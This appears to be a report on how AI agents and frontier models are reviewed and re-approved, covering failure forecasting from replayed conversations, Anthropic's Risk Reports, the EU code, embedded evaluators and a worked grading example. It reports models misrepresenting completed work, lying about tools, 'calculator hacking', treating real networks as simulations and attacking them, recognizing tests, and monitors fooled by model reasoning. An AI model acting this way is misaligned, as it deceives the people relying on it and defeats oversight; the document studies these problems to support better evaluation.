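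The forecasts were informative but uneven. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

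The last forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, and a drug maker would have little use for one that inaccurate. The method was better at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Across three releases, the rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The reruns correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

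On average, however, the reruns were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. That assumption gave the closer estimate for nine of the 20 kinds of failure. The reruns were closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed substantially, but an owner learns which rates those are only after the release. The researchers had also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, though before they looked at its results.

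Most of the largest errors came from differences between the system that produced the reruns and the one that served customers. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the likely main cause, a difference in how the two systems generated replies.

The new failure the method found was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. This failure first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later found it by applying their automatic search to reruns from before that release, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. This resembles testing stored batches of valsartan for NDMA, except that nobody had specified what to look for. However, this is only one success, and the failure was fairly common.

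### Tools that nobody can safely replay

Rerunning a chatbot's reply has no outside effects, but rerunning an agent could send a second refund or delete a file. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' results. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool results, and it had read-only access to network services.

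GPT-5.4 then acted as a judge, picking the real continuation of each session from a pair in which the other was simulated. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. This is limited evidence of realism because it comes from one judge, particularly since the researchers had tuned the simulation against that judge. A more reassuring result is that when GPT-5.4 reran its own sessions, its failure rates were similar to those in the real ones.

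The simulation is weakest where the new agent acts differently from the old one. Suppose a new version of the refund agent asks the courier for proof of delivery, which the old version never did. No stored answer exists, so the simulator has to invent one, and the right decision on the claim may depend on it. The owner could mark such cases and have a person review them, or leave them for a small trial with real claims.

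### What past use leaves out

Privacy rules limit which conversations a company can rerun. OpenAI's main study used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and the programming interface that other companies use to build agents. The forecasts therefore may not apply to an agent like the one that handles refunds, and its owner would have to rerun past claims instead. Removing customers' details from those claims protects their privacy but can spoil the test, because the agent may need a name and address to decide whether a claim is valid.

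Outsiders can forecast from public conversations, but less accurately. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

Even a perfect record of last month's work may not resemble next month's work. Many failure rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing its instructions during those weeks. New permissions are harder to test. An owner who plans to let the refund agent send emails can rerun old claims with an email tool, but the records contain no customer replies to those emails.

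Even a rerun of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Finding it would require deliberately choosing risky cases, which a model may recognize as tests.

### When the simulation was real

Models can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security exercises. In September, the company added a fourth incident and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

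Anthropic at first treated these incidents mainly as operational failures, since the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said. Claude Mythos 5 was much more likely to recognize a real system when it was shown individual pieces of evidence from its own incident without the rest of the record. During a rerun, clearer evidence that the system was real did little to change the model's actions until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, and that it was reckless about harm.

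Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it recognized that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic had seen no warning of misconduct this severe in its release tests. It had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has now built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the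 model to attack anything.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a separate incident at UK AISI and found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the test a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that some of these failures would not occur in real work, so the agent's owner should check production records for the same behavior and withhold the permission concerned until this check is done.

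An agent's written reasoning may not settle the question. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that nothing was real. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening in frontier models, which increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

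The incidents also show that an owner who replays old cases has to disconnect the refund agent from the payment system, because telling the agent that its payments are not real is no safeguard.

### What a clean test record can support

A clean test record shows that the agent can stay within its limits under test conditions. By the rule of three, 600 clean runs put its failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for work it handles the same way it handled the tests. Test results are enough to justify a limited trial, or to reject a new version that does worse than the old one on the same cases. They are not enough to renew an agent that has been working for months, because by then the owner has better evidence.

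The evidence is a random sample of finished cases. The refund agent cannot detect which claims someone will grade next week, so it has no particular basis for treating them differently. Sampling finished cases is also the closest match to drug manufacturing, where continued verification relies on routine batches.

The owner can then check the tests against the sample. Suppose the agent makes one wrong payment in 1,260 test cases and nine in 1,260 finished claims of the same kinds. If the true error rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The owner should base the renewal on the finished claims and find out what made the test cases easier to handle or easier to recognize as tests.

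Tests are still needed for deliberate attacks, severe failures too rare to appear in the sample, and changes that have not yet reached customers. The owner can make tests more realistic by building them from past failures. OpenAI did this in 2026, after incidents with a long-running agent led it to pause the agent's internal use. It found that improvements on the new tests carried over to safer behavior once the agent was back in use.

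## Scheduled reviews at AI companies and who checks them

Some AI developers already review their models on a schedule or after set events. These reviews cover a company's models in general, not one customer's agent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the most regular schedule, requiring the company to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. The EU's code of practice and the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely more on events to trigger reviews, such as a release or a jump in capability. Outside evaluators have also begun to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They can publish much of what they find, but they cannot stop a model's deployment.

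### What a Risk Report covers

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by the company's own models. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) still treated it as the latest version on November 6.

Each report describes the risks as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It covers every model the public can use on that date. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if the company has determined they could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale research without human help.

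Anthropic must also analyze an individual model between reports in two situations:

- It releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

Both triggers depend on Anthropic's judgment of what is significant. A series of small improvements might never set off either one, but the next scheduled report would still cover any publicly released model.

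For each kind of catastrophe, the report sets out the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, the safeguards in place, the risk that remains and whether the benefits justify it. Like a drug maker's annual review, it also looks back. Anthropic must describe how its safeguards have changed since the last report and say whether its decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable given what it has since learned.

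Anthropic's specialists draft the report and other staff criticize it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and development. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks of rival companies' models.

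### An argument instead of a limit

A Risk Report is mostly an argument, whereas a drug maker compares a measurement with a limit. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

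In 2024, Anthropic moved away from specifying tests in advance. It argued that such tests may miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Both points count against a renewal scheme that fixes all its tests at the start. An owner could address both by keeping a small set of tests unchanged, so that results stay comparable, and adding new ones at each review.

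A company can also change how it defines a threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again on July 8, a week before the August report's coverage date. It published both changes and explained that the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, had been hard to define. That explanation is plausible, but a reader of the report still has to check whether a result below the threshold reflects the model or a change in the threshold. A drug maker would have to justify a new specification separately from the results of the next batch.

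### From computing power to the calendar

Anthropic's earlier policies tied testing to progress as well as time. The 2023 version required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or three months of further improvements to a trained model. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from more efficient methods. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three months to six.

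A trigger based on computing power comes sooner when progress is faster. In one of the policy's illustrations, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, fourfold growth takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month deadline comes first. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and reaches the fourfold trigger after only 3.8 months. Under the current policy, Anthropic could still wait six months for a full report, unless a particular model triggered an individual analysis.

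Effective compute is a poor trigger for most agent owners, because they rent their models and do not know how the provider trained them. It also leaves out new tools and permissions. An owner could instead track how much work the agent has done, and hold a review after six months or 10,000 claims, whichever came first.

### What happens if a report is late or unfavorable?

No clause in the Responsible Scaling Policy makes a model's approval lapse when a report is late. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval then in force. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk and had allowed better testing, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A three-day delay hardly matters, and the reason was sensible, but a deadline does not force a decision if the company can extend it after missing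 it.

An unfavorable report does not suspend anything automatically either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company had no plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best released ones, but it was not slowing its development work in general. Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests several possible reasons for holding Model 2 back, including that Anthropic may have specialized it for internal tasks or considered it too dangerous to release.

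The original policy was stricter. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organization GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), recounts that Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, the world could end up less safe.

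The policy now commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them. Whatever its merits for a race between developers, this reasoning does not help the owner of a refund agent, who cannot excuse a leak of customers' details by showing that a rival's agent leaks them too.

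Anthropic can still pause when it chooses, and it has done so. On November 30, 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause did not apply to models already in use.

### The EU code of practice

The EU comes closer to conditional approval. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. The chapter covers large-scale risks such as help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

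A developer that signs the code carries out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. Along the way it runs lighter, often automated tests at "trigger points" chosen in advance. It can define these points by time, computing power, stage of development, the number of people with access or the tools the model can use. If the lighter tests give cause for concern, the developer looks more closely or repeats the full assessment. After release it keeps monitoring the model, for example through user feedback, incident reports and independent evaluators.

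Measure 4.1 requires the developer to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin allows for later improvements in the model, tests that understated its abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The refund agent's owner could use a similar margin. If graders miss one wrong payment in five, a measured rate of 0.4% means a true rate of 0.5%, so the owner would have to keep the upper bound on the measured rate below 0.4% to stay within a 0.5% limit.

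Measure 7.2 contains the idea most worth copying. The developer must write down why it considers the model's risks acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack because it loses track of its work after two hours. New software that keeps the model on track for two days would undermine that argument, so the developer should list such software in advance as a trigger for revalidation.

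The developer sends this justification to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". These grounds can include a listed condition coming true, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, or a discovery that casts doubt on the original tests. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

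The code also requires a developer to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The developer can skip an update if, for example, the model has not changed since the last one, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The exception for unchanged models is questionable for agents, because customers can get worse results from a model whose weights have not changed, as the faults in Claude's servers showed.

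Measure 4.2 of the code allows a developer to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise the developer must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, and then assess it again. The developer makes the initial determination itself, and it cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, while other developers have to show this another way. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or recall one, and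 impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie reassessments to changes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers each new frontier model the company plans to release, as well as changes in deployment that make an earlier assessment inapplicable, such as a significant new feature. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) calls for a risk assessment before a model's first release. The company assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, until it retires the model or releases a more capable one.

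| Framework | Fixed interval | Events that prompt an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 3 months of improvements | Fourfold increase in effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 6 months of improvements | Fourfold increase in effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Much more capable release; much riskier internal model |
| EU code, 2025 | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Any sign that the justification no longer holds |
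| OpenAI, 2025 | None | New frontier model; significant change in deployment |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None | First release; materially better version |

Google DeepMind's endpoint leaves a gap for agents because many customers keep using an older model after its successor appears, and that model can still become riskier if people connect it to new tools. Anthropic's Risk Reports are better in this respect because they cover every model still available to the public.

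### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Companies carry out all the reviews described so far on themselves. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may criticize the company publicly if they do not reveal confidential information. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but that check does not cover whether its conclusions were right.

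METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports that Anthropic has published under the policy. The first report came out in February 2026. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of that report's section on automated research, an original and an update, because it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But as long as the company holds a veto, readers cannot know whether it has blocked other reviews.

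Anthropic then offered better terms, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), published by the French technology site Clubic, reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require some redactions. EconoTimes also cited Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests matter even more for renewal, because without them a reviewer cannot compare this year's agent with last year's.

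### Did Anthropic understate its own acceleration?

METR's largest investigation so far concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

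METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On an index that combines many test scores, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

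These figures matter because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible.

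In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

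The disagreement is partly about how to handle uncertainty. A company that looked only at a central estimate of 1.97 could report that it had not reached a limit of 2. The refund agent's rule compares the upper confidence bound with the limit, so an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would fail.

Anthropic changed its own assessment soon afterwards. According to Cotra, it told investors early in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If Anthropic concludes that a model covered in it has crossed the threshold, and the public version leaves out important evidence, the policy will require a full outside review.

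According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check the central estimate.

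Bot Mutiny lists other limits on METR's independence. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

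### Four assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
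- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. As Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains, it wants to know how well they capture deception, manipulation and cheating.
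- Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its publication terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

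OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the program falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

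OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The restriction still seriously limits anyone looking for problems the company has not thought of. For instance, an employee may know that a monitor misses certain sessions, while the official documents describe it as complete.

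Outside testers have already found faults of this kind. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents and in three weeks found vulnerabilities in the July 21 version. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this. Under the EU's revised rules, drug makers should check after making a change, where appropriate, that it worked. An outside review of an agent should include the same step.

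### Quality units and inspectors

The Responsible Scaling Officer is Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a drug maker's quality unit. Both are part of the company and must approve important decisions. But US law requires a drug maker to have a quality unit and gives it authority to reject a batch, whereas Anthropic created its officer's powers and can change them. The officer also shares the final decision on a Risk Report with the CEO, and the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. An AI company that withdraws a leading model could also lose much of its revenue, while a drug maker that rejects a batch loses only that batch.

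FDA inspectors have powers that no embedded evaluator has. A US drug maker cannot limit an inspection to an approved list of staff, because the law treats a company's drugs as adulterated if it delays, refuses or limits an inspection. The FDA, not the company, also decides what to black out before it publishes a warning letter. Inspectors cannot close a factory themselves, but the FDA can block imports. In September 2018, after finding NDMA in Huahai's valsartan, it blocked imports of the company's ingredients and of drugs made with them.

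| Reviewer | Source of access | Control over publication | Power to stop the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug maker's quality unit | Law | Company | Can reject a batch |
| FDA inspectors | Law | FDA | FDA can block imports or go to court |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | None |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Agreement | Assessor, after OpenAI's redactions and possible delays | None |
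| EU AI Office | Law | European Commission | Commission can order a restriction or recall |

METR has one advantage over a visiting inspector because its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, long enough to learn where the important data were. Legal power to enter a building does not help much if inspectors do not know what to measure. The FDA, for example, twice listed quality defects at Huahai before the recall without finding the contaminant.

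A resident evaluator would be excessive for a company with one refund agent. Such a company could let someone outside the team that runs the agent choose which cases to grade and suspend the agent if necessary. An outside firm could regrade part of the sample once a year, and its contract should allow it to report to the company's board without the team's approval.

### How often should a company report?

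GovAI has argued for assessing risk continuously and reporting at least once a quarter. Recent progress supports a shorter interval. If models improve twice as fast as before, a company that reports every six months would have to report every three to keep the amount of change between reports the same. The evidence in a Risk Report can be about seven months old when the next one appears, if the coverage date is 30 days before publication and the next report comes six months later. Mowshowitz wrote of the August report that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier, but now "seems like quite a while".

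The main objection to quarterly reviews is that teams may put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods, as Anthropic found when it had to run its evaluations every three months. Outside reviews have also taken most of a quarter. METR's investigation lasted eleven weeks, and its two reviews of the August report appeared about ten and twelve weeks after publication. Quarterly reviews at that depth would keep reviewers constantly busy, and each review would come out just before the next report.

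More frequent reviews also mean more false alarms. If each review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a good agent, two reviews a year give a 10% chance of wrongly failing it at least once that year, and four give a 19% chance.

Drug makers keep routine data separate from the annual review. AI companies could likewise publish a few standard measures every month, such as the share of sessions that monitors flag, and the full argument every six months. If the monthly figures changed unexpectedly, the company would do the full review early. This would keep most of the benefit of GovAI's proposal without asking specialists to rewrite a long report four times a year.

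### Models replaced before their record is complete

Reviews and releases run on different schedules. The August Risk Report covered models in use on July 15, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. METR's review of the section on automated research came out on November 5, nearly four months after the coverage date. The review was still useful because it corrected the public account of a trend that continued. But it would have arrived late as evidence about a particular model for any customer who had already switched to another.

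If every review were tied to a release, some risks could be found too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while staff are using the model inside the company. Apollo cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face. It arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

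Rapid replacement also limits what an agent's owner can learn. Suppose the provider replaces the refund agent's model every ten weeks, and the owner grades 100 finished claims a week. The owner's usual test needs about 1,260 claims, which would take almost 13 weeks, so the owner would never finish testing a version before it was replaced. Even at 126 claims a week, the owner would finish the test only on the day the version was retired.

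The owner can also count some evidence from the old version. Suppose the old version made no wrong payments in 2,000 graded claims and the new one has made none in 400. The new claims alone put the error rate below about 0.75%, which does not meet a limit of 0.5%. If the owner counts each old claim as a fifth of a new one, the combined record is equivalent to 800 new claims and the bound falls to about 0.38%. If each old claim counts as a twentieth, the total is 500 and the bound is 0.6%, which is still too high. The decision therefore depends on the discount, which the owner has to choose before seeing the new results.

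Past replacements can help set that discount, which should differ by kind of failure. In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, GPT-5.4 misrepresented completed work almost exactly as often as GPT-5.2, but calculator hacking became more than three times as common. An owner with similar records could give considerable weight to old evidence about misrepresented work and almost none to old evidence about calculator hacking.

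The owner could also treat each new model as one batch from the provider's development process and ask whether that process reliably produces acceptable models. This is the closest parallel to drug manufacturing, but at one model every ten weeks, collecting 30 batches, the number used to set the tablet's control limits, would take almost six years. The provider would probably have changed its training methods many times by then.

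The software that enforces permissions, the order-lookup tool and the graders may all stay the same when the model changes, and so may the customers. Evidence about these parts remains valid as long as the new model uses them in the same way. An owner who keeps separate records for each part has to rebuild only the model's record. The owner can also ask the provider for a longer overlap between versions, so that the approved version keeps handling most claims while the new one builds up a record.

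## One agent taken through a renewal decision

In this constructed example, a retailer runs a customer-service agent that answers questions, issues refunds and edits customers' records. It has wider permissions than the refund agent and handles 20,000 cases a week. Its approval expires at the end of each quarter unless someone renews it. The figures for the agent and its grader are invented, but such agents exist. On November 30, 2026, Amazon's cloud business announced customer-service agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

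### The envelope

A run is one case, from the customer's first message to the agent's last.

| Item | Limit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers who have signed in | Software blocks anyone else |
| Tools | Order lookup; refunds of up to $100 to the original card; edits to names, addresses and delivery preferences | Software blocks anything else |
| Unauthorized irreversible actions | None known | Software compares every action with the permissions; staff report incidents |
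| False claims of completed work | At most 1% of runs | Weekly grading and human checks |

The agent makes a false claim of completed work when, for example, it tells a customer a refund is on its way but the payment system has no record of one. Such claims can be expensive. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers.

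Coding agents' false claims are often of this kind. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classed 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected as overstated success. In one case, an agent sent its code to the wrong place and reported "Done." A possible explanation, from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), is that harder tasks take more effort to do, while claiming to have done them still takes little. The retailer's rate could therefore rise if its customers' cases became harder, even if the agent didn't change.

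The grader needs the agent's records as well as its messages to detect a false claim. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the modified agents' claims with their action logs and the files they produced. In 13 of 33 runs, at least one claim contradicted the evidence. The log alone is not enough, because an action can be logged as complete and still leave the files wrong. The retailer therefore gives its grader both the payment log and the final customer record.

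### Correcting the grader's count

Each week, software picks 5,000 runs at random and an AI grader checks them. It flags 1.5%, or 75 runs. Suppose the grader catches 80% of true failures and clears 99% of good runs. If the true failure rate is *r*, the share it flags is

*f* = 0.80*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*f* − 0.01) / 0.79 = (0.015 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 0.63%

Statisticians devised this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders. Using it here, we estimate that about 25 of the 75 flagged runs contain a real failure and the other 50 are false alarms. The grader also misses about six failures a week.

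*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak. A grader that caught only 20% of failures would lower the divisor from 0.79 to 0.19, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the flagged share would shift the estimate by more than half a percentage point.

### Why the weekly chart can miss a breach

The retailer plots the flagged share every week. With an average of 1.5% and 5,000 runs, the standard deviation is 0.172 percentage points, so the upper control limit is 2.02%. But if the true failure rate rose to 1%, the edge of the envelope, the grader would flag only 1.79% of runs. The chance of an alarm would be about 12% in any one week, and the chance of no alarm all quarter would be about one in five.

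A CUSUM chart, which adds up small excesses from week to week, would detect the same rise in about four weeks on average instead of eight, with a similar rate of false alarms. Both charts can prompt an early investigation, but they cannot show that the agent is within its limit.

For the renewal decision, the retailer pools the 13 weeks. The grader has flagged 975 of 65,000 runs, again 1.5%. The standard error of the flagged share is 0.048 points, or 0.060 points after dividing by 0.79. Adding 1.645 times 0.060 to the estimate gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.73%, which is below the limit.

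However, pooling can hide a late decline. An agent that failed in 0.4% of runs for nine weeks and in 1.15% for the last four would also average 0.63%. The retailer therefore also requires the estimate for the last four weeks to be below 1%.

It also fixes the date of the decision in advance, because repeated checks make an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports that when a 95% interval was recalculated after each of 3,000 runs, it contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of simulations.

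### Why the grader must be validated first

The bound of 0.73% treats the grader's error rates as known exactly. A small change in one of them reverses the decision:

| Good runs cleared | Estimated failure rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 0% | 0.10% |
| 99.0% | 0.63% | 0.73% |
| 99.3% | 1.01% | 1.11% |
| 99.5% | 1.26% | 1.36% |

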